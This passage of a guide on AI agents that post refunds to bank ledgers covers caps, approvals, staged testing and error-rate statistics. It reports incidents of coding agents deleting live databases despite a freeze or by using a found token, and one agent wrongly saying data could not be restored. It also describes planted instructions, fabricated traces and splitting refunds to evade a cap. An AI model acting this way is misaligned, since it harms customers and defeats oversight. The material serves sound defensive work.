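| Escalate | It waits for a person | The customer says a clerk promised to waive the fee |
| Auto-execute | It posts at once | The fee schedule does not include the charge |
| Observe | It posts, with a flag for later review | The bank introduced this type of fee last week |

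"Observe" is the outcome most open to misuse, because the entry has already posted by the time anyone looks at the flag. It helps a bank learn how its agent behaves but doesn't protect the affected balance.

According to Boksic, five factors determine how strictly the engine treats an action: how reversible it is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Most of these are stable for fee refunds. Unusualness is harder to judge because, as Boksic points out, the bank must already know what normal looks like. A new agent has no history, so the bank might escalate a large share of its refunds in the first weeks and fewer as a pattern emerges.

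The envelope's main weakness is that the agent fills it in. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a planted instruction could lead an agent to fabricate an internally consistent trace. The fee-refund agent might report that it had consulted the fee schedule when it had not. Boksic's remedy is an independent record of the agent's requests, which his company, Treblle, sells. A bank can get much of the benefit more simply by having the refund tool look up the fee instead of relying on the envelope for it.

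Banks can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. They can build the agent so that it produces a governance record before each action, or put a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their outgoing calls. The gateway is safer for a ledger because a faulty agent can't skip it, provided the gateway is the agent's only route to the ledger.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate the direction of either. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a law-firm commentary, nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because MAS's earlier frameworks, such as its 2018 principles on fairness and ethics in AI, also began as voluntary guidance and now shape its conversations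 with firms. This assumption is reasonable, but it is still a prediction. There is little public evidence that the design works, and the use cases that Fintech News Singapore lists come almost entirely from companies that helped to write the white paper.

### A £35 refund and a £5,000 refund

Suppose a customer complains about a £35 charge that the bank dropped from its fee schedule in March. The agent proposes a refund, and its envelope contains the fee's reference, the amount, the account entry and the current schedule. The checkpoint matches the agent's key to the registry, then retrieves the agent's mandate, which allows one refund of up to £200 per fee. The refund passes, and the engine selects auto-execute because the sum is small and the customer has had no other refunds this year. The refund tool posts the debit and credit, and the log stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied,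 the outcome and the time each stage took.

Suppose a business customer says the bank wrongly charged a £5,000 arrangement fee on a loan. The customer may well be right, and the agent may have excellent evidence. The identity check passes as before, but the amount is 25 times the cap.

The next step depends on what the bank means by its cap. If £200 is the most the agent may post without approval, the engine escalates the request, and the entry waits until someone releases it. If £200 is the most the agent may ever post, the engine denies the request. The agent then hands the complaint to a member of staff, who prepares a refund under their own name for a colleague to approve. The fee-refund agent has the stricter cap. This takes more staff time, but the person preparing the entry has to look up the fee, a step they could skip if they were only releasing a finished entry.

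An agent whose request is refused may try to reach its goal another way, such as by proposing 25 refunds of £200, each within the cap. The refund tool prevents this if it accepts only a fee's reference, because each fee can then be refunded only in full and only once. A tool that let the agent enter amounts would also need a limit on the total refunded to each customer.

Escalation can also fail without anyone noticing. Boksic quotes the white paper's complaint that escalation today means "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", and adds that it has no deadline or audit record. The bank should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. For a refund, the safe choice is to let the request expire unposted and tell the customer that the complaint is still open.

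### How much an agent can lose before anyone notices

A bank can put an upper limit on the damage from a faulty agent with a short formula:

**exposure = cap per entry × entries per hour × hours until detection**

If the fee-refund agent goes wrong and the bank takes three hours to stop its postings, the exposure is £200 per refund × 500 refunds per hour × 3 hours = £300,000. The time should include any delay between an alarm and the last posting. Every extra quarter of an hour adds £25,000.

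The exposure is the product of the three terms, so halving any one of them halves the exposure. The bank should therefore start with the term that costs least to lower.

| Change | Exposure |
|---|---|
| None | £300,000 |
| Halve the rate to 250 entries an hour | £150,000 |
| Lower the cap to £50 | £75,000 |
| Add a ceiling of £20,000 an hour on total refunds | £60,000 |
| Detect the fault in 30 minutes | £50,000 |

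The cap is usually the easiest term to lower because it is a single setting. If most of the bank's fees are £35, a cap of £50 sends only a few complaints to staff. Halving the rate makes customers wait at busy times. Detecting faults within 30 minutes requires an alarm that runs all day, someone to answer it and some tolerance for false alarms. But with a cap below £35, the agent could no longer do its job. At exactly £35 the exposure is still £52,500, so any further reduction has to come from the rate or the detection time.

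An hourly ceiling achieves nearly as much as a low cap and still lets the agent make an occasional £200 refund. At full speed, 500 refunds of £35 come to £17,500 an hour, so a ceiling of £20,000 would rarely interfere with normal work. A ceiling is harder to build than a cap because the program has to keep a running total. Suppose £150 remains and two copies of the agent each ask to refund £100 at once. If both requests are checked against the total before either posts, both will pass, and the bank will exceed its ceiling by £50. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), another work in progress, proposes a shared record in which requests reserve their amounts one at a time before posting. The second request would then fail because only £50 would be left. The draft also gives each mandate an expiry date, so that a forgotten agent eventually loses its authority.

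The formula describes a fault in which every entry is wrong, at the cap and at full speed, which is fairly easy to notice. Suppose instead that one refund in ten is wrong and that all refunds are for £35. On a full day of 4,000 entries, the agent would give away £14,000 and the daily total would look normal. If nobody noticed, the loss would pass £300,000 on the 22nd working day. Neither the cap nor the hourly ceiling would stop this second fault, so the bank may need to worry about it more than the first.

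The cap also does not stop duplicate payments, which the idempotency key is meant to catch. King Yew C, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, points out that a duplicate payment appears authorised and so passes every check not designed to detect repeats.

Three hours at full speed could also leave 1,500 customers with wrong balances, and the bank would have to write to each of them even if it recovered every pound.

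### Should the agent post at all?

Banks and software companies have settled on three different answers to how much of the last step an agent should take.

The most cautious designs let the agent propose an entry and have fixed code post it. Dakota, a payments company, allows its agent to draft a payment plan from a message or an invoice, but someone has to sign the plan before any money moves. The documentation for Vexa, a system for running agents, limits the agent to proposing when its input comes from an email or a web page, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A person approves the proposal and trusted code carries it out. Under this rule the fee-refund agent could never post, because every complaint it reads comes from outside the bank.

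The fixed code can sometimes replace the human approver too. The agent could read the complaint and only identify the disputed fee. The code would then look up that fee, compare it with the schedule for the date of the charge, and refund it if the schedule did not allow it. An agent that picked the wrong fee would do little harm, because the code would refund that fee only if it had been charged in error, in which case the bank owed the customer the money anyway. This is the best design for any complaint that the fee schedule can settle. It fails for complaints that depend on something no program can look up, such as a clerk's promise over the phone, which are the cases where a language model's judgement would be most useful.

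A second school, which includes SAFR, lets the agent post alone within a mandate because staff can't review every write at the speed the agent works. If an agent posted 500 refunds an hour and each took two minutes to review, the bank would need 17 people reviewing constantly. Supporters can add that a £35 mistake is small and that the bank can usually correct it. Charltons Quantum overstates what the checkpoint does when it calls it the machine-speed equivalent of "four-eyes" approval, another name for maker-checker. The checkpoint applies only the rules the bank has given it, and a refund to a customer who doesn't deserve one may satisfy them all. A second person can notice something that nobody thought to write a rule about.

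Others want a person to approve every entry. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same movement of money. An agent that can do all three removes the separation of duties that companies have relied on for decades. The article warns that approval is useless if the agent controls what happens afterwards. If a clerk approves a £35 refund and the agent then submits the entry itself, it could change the amount to £350 or name another account. Finance chiefs are therefore tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account. The refund tool can store the proposal when the clerk sees it and post the stored version, so the agent never handles it again.

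The disagreement is about how much of a decision a program can verify, which varies between complaints even for a single agent. A bank can have fixed code post the refunds that the schedule determines and send disputed promises to a person. That leaves far fewer cases for the agent to decide alone, and the bank should allow this only once it knows how often the agent gets them wrong.

### A deployed system: Ryt Bank

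*Banking Done Right* describes the language-model agents of Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia. When the paper appeared in October 2025, the system had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month.

After the payment agent extracts the details of a transfer and the validator checks them, the bank's own systems check the balance, apply transaction limits and screen for money laundering. The customer then sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit it. Malaysian rules require this explicit action for every transfer. They also require a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or password, for merchant payments above 250 ringgit. For transfers between people, the extra proof is required once either the transfer or the day's total passes 250 ringgit. Counting the day's total stops someone from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large transfer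 into small ones.

The bank tolerates hallucinations (details the model has made up) in at most 0.5% of high-stakes interactions, such as transfers. If all 80,000 monthly transactions were high-stakes, that limit would permit 400 hallucinations a month. *Banking Done Right* calls such errors rare in transactions but gives no rate. The bank relies on the validator, the model's own guardrails and the customer's confirmation to keep these errors from affecting payments. Some of the paper's authors work for the bank or for the company that built the model, so the account is not independent.

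Customer approval suits transfers because the customer knows whom they meant to pay and loses money if the details are wrong. It would be worthless for fee refunds, because a customer offered £35 that the bank doesn't owe gains by approving it. A bank employee has to approve refunds instead, but that employee doesn't know what happened and has no money of their own at stake. Ryt Bank is therefore good evidence that an agent can prepare payments safely at a moderate scale, but weak evidence about whether bank staff can supervise one.

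### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

An error at Citigroup, which involved no AI agent, shows how staff approval can fail. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). According to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, which cites the Financial Times, a payments employee and a second employee both missed the error before the payment was cleared for processing the next day. A third employee found it an hour and a half after processing. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

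Citigroup defended its other controls in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Citigroup Accidentally Sends $81 Trillion To Client, Reverses Error Within Hours*. The bank said its detective controls promptly identified an inputting error between two of its own ledger accounts, and that it could not have executed a payment of that size. This may be true, but it concerns payments leaving the bank. The failure that matters for an agent with write access is that the wrong entry still reached the ledger.

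The amount was almost 290 billion times too large. A program that compared it with any plausible maximum would have refused it, which is a strong argument for applying fixed limits before human review. Two people missing such an obvious error also suggests that a second approval may add less protection than it seems to. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten should together miss only one in a hundred if they work independently, but a reviewer who assumes that a colleague has already looked may add almost nothing.

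One incident can't show how often reviewers fail, because the errors they catch rarely make the news. The incident was not a complete oddity, though. *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in one year.

Staff who review the fee-refund agent's work would have a harder task in one respect, since a wrong £35 refund looks just like a right one. They would need the charge and the fee schedule beside each proposal, and enough time to compare them. The bank can test reviewers by adding known errors to the queue. If they catch only 12 of 20, approval is stopping little more than half of the agent's mistakes. Fast detection also matters more with an agent, because the fee-refund agent could post 750 entries in the 90 minutes Citigroup took to find one bad entry.

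### The Binance theft

Caps and approvals that stop honest mistakes may not stop an attacker who gains control of the systems that enforce them. In October 2026 thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), Binance's investigation found that the attackers had compromised an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process. From there they used an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy software. They later used stolen credentials to launch the theft.

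The AI tool was one part of a months-long campaign, and a cryptocurrency exchange differs from a bank in many ways, so the case does not show how likely a bank is to suffer something similar. It does show why authentication is not enough, because a system that checks only whether a credential is valid will accept a stolen one. It also shows that an internal AI tool can be dangerous even if it cannot move money, because whoever controls a tool that can reach many employees' machines can reach them too.

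An attacker targeting the fee-refund agent would gain most by compromising the program that limits it. By changing that program's settings, the attacker could raise the cap from £200 to £200,000, which would increase three hours' exposure from £300,000 to £300 million. The bank should therefore extend the FDIC's two-person rule for master files to these limits, and no internal AI tool should hold credentials that can change them. The bank can also set a separate ceiling inside the ledger, controlled by a different team, so that an attacker would have to get past both limits.

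Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools, access controls and the affected wallet system, and is bringing in outside experts to review the incident, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). A bank can commission an outside review before its agent first posts to the ledger, and ask the reviewers to trace every way a person or program could change the agent's limits.

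## Stages of testing before live posting

An outside review can identify the worst the fee-refund agent could do, but testing is needed to show how it usually behaves. A sensible plan has six stages, in which the agent replays old complaints, works on a copy of the ledger, decides live complaints without posting, posts with a person's approval, posts without approval for a few customers, and finally does so for everyone. No regulator prescribes this exact sequence, but it puts the least expensive tests first, so most faults appear before they can cause losses.

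### Replaying old complaints

The bank gives the agent the messages from perhaps 2,000 closed complaints, each with the account history and fee schedule as they stood when the message was sent. A program then compares the agent's decisions with the known outcomes. The history must end at the date of the complaint, or the agent may see the refund that a clerk posted the next morning and copy the answer.

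An agent can decide the same case differently each time, so testers should run every complaint through the agent several times. If it refunds a fee in seven runs out of ten, at least three of those decisions are wrong, whatever the right answer is.

The known answers came from clerks, whose decisions may have been wrong. If clerks used to refund angry customers to end the call, an agent that correctly follows the fee schedule will score badly. An experienced colleague should therefore make a new decision on every case where the agent and the clerk disagree.

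Replay can't show how the agent handles a fee the bank has just introduced. It also can't show whether the refund tool works, because nothing posts. The bank should set separate pass marks for wrong refunds and wrong refusals before the test starts. If it set one only for wrong refunds, an agent that refused every customer would pass. How many correct decisions the bank needs to see is a separate statistical question.

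### Working on a copy of the ledger

The next stage uses a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the ledger's real software on copied data. The agent calls the real refund tool, which posts to the copy. Testers can then trace a £35 refund through the overdraft interest, the statement, the overnight batch and the general ledger. They can also cause failures deliberately, which they could never do on the live ledger.

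Some evidence suggests that rehearsing changes on copies helps. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a test in which leading AI models, acting alone, broke live database clusters 13 times. The company then divided the work so that one AI role drafted each change and rehearsed it on a clone of the database, a second reviewed the draft and measurements from the clone, and a fixed program applied the changes the reviewer approved. This blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and still approved 99.7% of the safe ones. PostgresAI sells database cloning, so it has a stake in the result. The test also combined rehearsal with review, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the clones. Finally, the models were changing databases, which requires much wider access than the fee-refund agent has.

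Under EU rules, a bank may normally keep customer data in test environments only if it is anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised. If the bank randomises the dates of charges, the agent can no longer compare them with the fee schedule. The bank can instead replace names and account numbers consistently and keep the dates and amounts the agent needs. Complaints are harder to strip of personal details because customers write about their addresses, illnesses and divorces.

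A sandbox can't reveal faults that depend on conditions it lacks, such as the live system's traffic or exact settings. The agent moves to the next stage when every fault test has passed, the copied ledger reconciles to the penny, and testers have tried the sandbox's credentials on the live ledger and confirmed that they don't work.

### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the agent decides live complaints, but the bank only compares its decisions with the clerks' and never posts them. The clerks handle the same complaints as usual without seeing the agent's decisions, since a clerk who sees one may simply agree with it. The agent's credential should allow it to read the ledger but not post to it.

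The shadow run shows how the agent handles current complaints, including those about new fees and new scams, using live data feeds. It should run long enough to include a month end, when many fees fall due.

Suppose the agent and the clerks agree on 950 of 1,000 complaints. A senior colleague examines the other 50 and finds the agent right in 30 and the clerk right in 20. The agent looks better than the staff, but both may have been wrong about some of the 950, so the colleague should also examine a random sample of those.

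A shadow run can't reveal faults in posting, because the agent never posts. It also hides some faults in the agent's decisions. If the agent would have refunded the same fee twice, staff may not notice, because the clerk has already refunded it once and closed the complaint. The bank should move to the next stage only when it can explain why the agent and the clerks disagreed, including in cases where the agent was right.

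### Posting live in small steps

In the fourth stage, the agent prepares real refunds and a person approves each one before it posts. This tests the live connection to the ledger and shows how customers respond to the agent's letters. It also tests the reviewers. At two minutes a refund, two reviewers can check only 60 refunds an hour, while the agent might eventually post 500.

The review stage can't show what the agent does unsupervised, because reviewers correct its mistakes before they have any effect. A low rate of corrections might mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that reviewers have stopped checking its work. The bank can find out whether reviewers are still checking by planting known errors. It should move to the next stage only if reviewers catch nearly all of them and rarely need to correct anything else.

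Next, the agent posts alone for a small group of customers under tighter limits. With a cap of £50 an entry and 20 entries an hour, three hours of undetected failure would expose the bank to at most £3,000, compared with £300,000 at the normal limits. This stage is the first real test of the alarms. The bank should choose the accounts at random rather than use those of employees and their families, who are more forgiving than other customers and less likely to attempt fraud.

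Wider release should also happen in steps, perhaps to 5% of customers, then 25%, then all of them. Testing with a small group won't show what happens at full volume, or what fraudsters will try once they learn that a program issues refunds. The agent moves to the next step when the bank's own checks, rather than its customers, have been finding the errors, and when staff have stopped the agent within the time the bank assumed when it set the limits.

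### Who signs, and what sends the agent back

The people who built the agent should not be the ones who declare it ready. A reasonable division gives each decision to whoever understands the evidence and would have to deal with the failure:

| Stage | Who signs | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Head of complaints | Too many wrong refunds or wrong refusals |
| Copy of the ledger | Finance and security | A duplicate, an unreconciled penny or an entry outside the mandate |
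| Shadow run | Head of complaints and independent risk staff | A pattern of disagreement that nobody can explain |
| Approval of each entry | Operations manager and independent risk staff | Frequent corrections, or planted errors that reviewers miss |
| Small live group | The executive accountable for the agent | A fault that customers find before the bank does |
| Wider release | The same executive, on the risk staff's advice | A new model, tool, instruction or type of fee |

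How far back the agent goes depends on the problem. A new language model should start again at replay, because any of its decisions may differ. A change to the refund tool can start in the sandbox. The bank also has to know when a change has happened. JPMorganChase warned the FSB that an agent's dependencies may behave differently after a model or system update, so a bank that rents its model should insist on a fixed version and on notice before the supplier replaces it.

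### Testing everything around the model

A model that decides every complaint correctly can still cause wrong entries if the software around it fails. JPMorganChase wants banks to evaluate a workflow that includes the agent's tools, retrieval, memory and coordinating software.

For the fee-refund agent, five parts need tests of their own:

- **Tools.** Testers ask the refund tool to refund a fee that the bank has already refunded, a fee on a closed account and a fee that never existed. It should refuse all three.
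- **Permissions.** Testers use the agent's credential directly, without the model, and try to refund £201 or change a customer's address. This shows what an attacker who stole the credential could do.
- **Approval path.** A tester approves a £35 refund, changes the request to £350 and submits it. Another leaves a request unanswered to see whether it expires.
- **Data feeds.** Testers supply last year's fee schedule, half an account history, or nothing at all. The agent should stop and ask for help, since an empty reply may mean that the feed has failed and not that the customer paid no fees.
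- **Reconciliation.** Testers remove one refund from the general ledger's totals in the sandbox and wait to see whether anyone notices.

Each of these tests has a definite right answer, so a program can repeat most of them overnight whenever anything changes. They are easier to interpret than tests of the agent's judgement, and a bank has little excuse for skipping them.

### A refund whose reply never arrives

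The most important fault test for a ledger takes a few minutes to set up. A customer in the sandbox has £85 and the bank owes her a £35 refund, so her balance should end at £120. Testers put a small program between the refund tool and the ledger that passes the request on but discards the reply.

The ledger posts a customer's £35 refund and her balance rises to £120. The agent receives no response for 30 seconds and tries again. The ledger then posts a second £35, raising her balance to £155, unless the requests carry an idempotency key.

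Testers should then repeat the test and discard the request instead of the reply, so that the ledger never receives the first attempt. The agent can't tell the two faults apart, because in both it sends a request and hears nothing. The customer's final balance depends on the design:

| Design | Reply lost | Request lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never retries | £120 | £85 |
| Agent retries without a key | £155 | £120 |
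| Agent retries with a new key each time | £155 | £120 |
| Agent retries with a key derived from the original fee | £120 | £120 |

Only the last design gives the right balance in both columns. A bank that tested only lost requests might think all three designs with retries were safe. The flaw in the new-key design is the easiest to miss in a review, because the ledger does support idempotency keys.

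Reconciliation would not find the extra £35, because it appears in both sets of records.

Retries also tend to come in bursts, because a slow ledger delays many replies at once. If 100 refunds of £35 each go through four times, the bank pays £14,000 instead of £3,500.

The key may still fail in cases the basic test doesn't cover. Testers should send two requests with the same key at the same instant, since a ledger that checks for the key before either request has finished may post both. They should crash the ledger just after it posts, in case it saves the entry but loses the key. They should also retry after a week, because a ledger that deletes old keys will treat a late repeat as new. They should reuse a key with a different amount, which the ledger should reject as an error.

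### Complaints written to deceive the agent

Ordinary complaints reveal little about how the agent behaves when someone tries to manipulate it, so testers write hostile ones. In some, the customer claims that a manager has already approved the refund. Others contain instructions hidden in an attached document, or spread a false story over several messages that each look harmless. JPMorganChase's list of risks also includes tampering with the results that tools return to the agent and planting false information in its memory for later use.

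These tests should measure how often the trick gets the agent to propose a refund that the bank doesn't owe. They should separately measure what posts if the trick works completely. For this, testers can send the worst requests they can think of straight to the refund tool, which should stop every refund above £200 and every payment that isn't a refund.

It can't stop a £35 refund that looks valid, so the first measurement still matters. The agent's letters also need checking, because a customer might use a complaint to trick the agent into revealing another customer's details, even if it posts nothing to the ledger.

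The bank should keep some hostile complaints secret from the developers. Otherwise they may adjust the agent until it recognises those particular messages, which would raise its score without making it much harder to deceive. Even a secret set becomes outdated as fraudsters invent new approaches. A good result is a reason to move the agent to the next stage, but not to loosen the limits outside the model.

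### What the rules require

EU law requires much of this testing, but not the six stages. Article 24 of DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to run a testing programme and fix the weaknesses they find. The testers must be independent, but may be employees if the firm avoids conflicts of interest. At least once a year, firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function. Article 25 lists suitable methods, including scenario-based, performance, end-to-end and penetration tests.

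A yearly test is too infrequent for an agent whose model or instructions may change every month. More useful detail comes from the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which adds binding technical standards to DORA:

| Article | What it requires | What it means for the fee-refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Separation of live systems from development and testing, including accounts, data and connections | The sandbox needs its own credentials and no route to the live ledger |
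| 15 | Testing of all requirements, and an approval process before deployment | The bank has to write down what the agent must do before it can test it |
| 16 | Testing and approval before use and after maintenance, in proportion to how critical the system is | A repaired refund tool needs testing again |
| 17 | Independence between those who approve a change and those who request or implement it | The developers can't approve their own release |

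Article 17 also requires fall-back procedures for changes that fail. It covers all changes to software, systems and security parameters. Rewording the agent's instructions can alter its decisions as much as new code can, so a bank would be wise to treat rewording as a change too.

Article 8 permits some testing in live systems if the bank clearly identifies the testing, gives reasons for it, limits its duration and gets the relevant function's approval. A shadow run probably falls under Article 8 because it uses live cases and data feeds. If so, an open-ended shadow run would break the rule even if it posted nothing.

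Other parts of the regulation fit agents less well. Article 16 requires source code reviews, which make sense for the refund tool, but reviewers can't tell from a language model's code which complaints it will treat as valid.

US banks have no single equivalent. Examiners use an IT handbook from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US banking regulators. The handbook covers testing and change management but does not itself impose requirements. The FDIC's two-person rule for master files serves a similar purpose to Article 17.

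In Singapore, MAS has published a toolkit for managing AI risk, developed with 24 banks and other financial institutions. The toolkit calls for controls throughout an AI system's life, which QA Financial takes to include validation before launch, control of later changes and monitoring in use. None of these documents specifies how accurate an agent should be before it posts its first refund.

### TSB's missing test

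In April 2018, the UK bank TSB moved its customers from Lloyds Banking Group's systems to a new platform built by SABIS, a technology company in TSB's own group. The migration did not involve an AI agent, but its failure shows how a shortcut that sounds reasonable can make a test ineffective.

TSB had designed two data centres to share the work, so that either could take over if the other failed. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, TSB planned to test both together under heavy load. That would have taken some live services, such as cash machines, offline for three or four hours. SABIS proposed testing one centre instead, and TSB agreed, reasoning that if one centre could cope with the load, two would cope easily.

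The fault appeared only when both centres were running. After a customer logged in through one, the next request sometimes went to the other, which had no record of the login. Many customers could not use the app or internet banking, although their data had moved across correctly. The PRA says TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the errors, but does not say the full test would have caught this fault.

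TSB also lacked a pre-production environment (a test system that closely matches the live one), though its contract with SABIS had envisaged one. Without it, TSB ran most of its load tests on the live platform, where it had to protect real customers from the tests. It also ran out of time for a dedicated round of regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that newer code has not broken anything.

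Nobody documented the decision to test only one data centre or referred it to senior managers. The 65-page final test report mentioned it, but as a reason to expect better performance in live use. Heads of department relied on a two-page summary sent at 5.19 pm the day before the board met. TSB had also ignored a warning when some services moved to the new platform early and suffered outages. The bank treated these as initial problems that would pass before the main move.

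The failure affected all of TSB's branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December 2018. It paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022, the Bank of England announced that the two UK regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million. The PRA, which is part of the Bank of England, later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. In announcing that fine, the Bank of England criticised him for not properly considering whether to investigate further before he assured the board that the supplier was ready. This is a good reason for anyone asked to sign off an agent to read the test results as well as the summary.

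The fee-refund agent could have a fault much like TSB's. If the bank tests one copy of the agent and then runs two in live service, it won't discover that both can spend the last £150 of the hourly ceiling at once. The sandbox should run as many copies as the live service.

### When test and live systems are not separate

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

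The warnings were only text given to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced them. The more fundamental problem was that development and live use shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned empty results, so testers should include empty results among the faults they simulate.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr describes this as deception, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been wrong. Either way, bank staff should use the recovery system itself to find out what data they can restore, rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

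Replit now gives each published app a separate live database, which the agent can read through a copy but can't modify. Structural changes the agent makes to the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try them on a temporary copy first. Separating the databases has therefore moved the risk to publication, which a person has to approve.

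A second case shows that separate test and live environments are not enough if a credential works in both. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, which is used for testing. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

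Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, gave its account of the deletion in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but this one covered the whole account, and Railway carried out the deletion at once. Railway later recovered the data and now delays such deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

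PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He pointed out that Railway let a single call delete the data without confirmation. He and Railway each have an obvious reason to emphasise the other's part in the failure, but they agree that the token was too broad.

Neither company was a bank, and the fee-refund agent should have no tool that can delete anything. But a test agent at a bank could still find a live credential in a file a developer had forgotten, as PocketOS's agent did. Before the sandbox stage begins, the bank should search the test machines for live credentials and set the live ledger to refuse all requests from the test network, even those with valid credentials.

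## How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the fee-refund agent makes no mistakes in a shadow run, in which it decides live complaints without posting anything. Its error rate could still be above zero. The bank can calculate how high the rate might be, but the answer depends heavily on whether the agent's mistakes would happen singly or in groups.

### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's true error rate, the share of decisions it would get wrong in the long run. The chance that any one decision is right is 1 − p. If decisions are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, the chance that all n decisions are right is (1 − p)^n.

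The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3:

**p ≈ 3 / n**

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n after n independent decisions with no errors. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such tests would have no errors.

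A 30-day shadow run with 4,000 decisions a day gives n = 120,000, so the bound is 3/120,000, or 0.0025%. At that rate the agent would post one wrong entry every ten days. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show it. To bring the bound down to one wrong entry a year, which is one in a million decisions at 250 working days a year, the bank would need three million clean decisions. That would take three years.

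A test record with one mistake is still useful evidence. The mistake raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which for this agent is a change from one wrong entry every ten days to one about every six. The bank therefore has little reason to explain a mistake away to keep the record clean.

The number n should include only decisions that somebody has properly checked, not every case where the agent and the clerk agreed. If a senior colleague checks a random 3,000 of the 120,000 decisions and finds no errors, the bound is 0.1%, or four wrong entries a day. If that colleague would notice only 60% of errors, the bound rises to about 0.17%.

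### When mistakes come in groups

The agent's decisions are unlikely to be independent of each other. If it misreads the rule on overdraft fees charged over a bank holiday, it will probably make the same mistake for every customer who complains about such a fee. The bank therefore learns almost nothing from the thousandth such complaint that it didn't learn from the first few.

Suppose the 120,000 complaints fall into 300 kinds of 400 each, and the agent gets either every complaint of a given kind right or every one wrong. The test then amounts to 300 trials, so the bound on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. That is 400 times the earlier bound and allows 40 wrong entries a day.

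Most agents will fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a correlation, ρ, that is 0 when mistakes are scattered at random and 1 when every case of a kind succeeds or fails together. With m cases of each kind, the effective number of trials is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For this shadow run, m is 400:

| Correlation within a kind | Effective trials | Upper bound on error rate | Wrong entries a day at that rate |
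|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 0.0025% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | about 24,000 | 0.012% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | about 2,900 | 0.10% | 4 |
| 1 | 300 | 1% | 40 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the bound five times higher. The bank can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because there are no mistakes to compare. It can check whether the agent's mistakes in earlier tests cluster. If it has none to check, it would be prudent to assume a high correlation.

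The 1% figure also depends on the 300 kinds of complaint being a fair sample of everything the agent will meet. If the agent is consistent within each kind, the remaining risk comes only from kinds that did not appear in the test.

### Cases the test did not contain

A complaint that arises on average every 60 working days has about a 61% chance of not appearing in a 30-day run. A slightly longer run won't fix this, because there will always be rarer complaints. The bank can have experienced staff write examples of rare cases, such as a fee charged to a customer who has died, and test the agent on those separately. This would show whether the agent can handle those cases, but not how often they will occur.

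Month-end is harder to test because it affects many complaints at once. The overnight batch takes longer, and the agent may read out-of-date balances. A 30-day run contains one or two month-ends, and if something about them causes the agent to make errors, thousands of decisions may count as only one trial. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such a small n, but the original equation gives an upper bound of 95% for n = 1, so one clean month-end is compatible with errors at nearly all the others. The bank can replay several old month-ends on a copy of the ledger, which is much faster than waiting for new ones.

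Customers can also change their behaviour. Suppose the agent always grants a refund when a complaint uses a particular false story, but only one complaint in 100,000 uses it during the test. Then someone publishes a video explaining the trick, and the share rises to one in 100. The agent now posts 40 wrong refunds a day, although nobody has changed it. A shadow run is a particularly poor guide to this risk, because it pays no refunds and so gives customers no reason to share the story.

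### Reliability over repeated attempts

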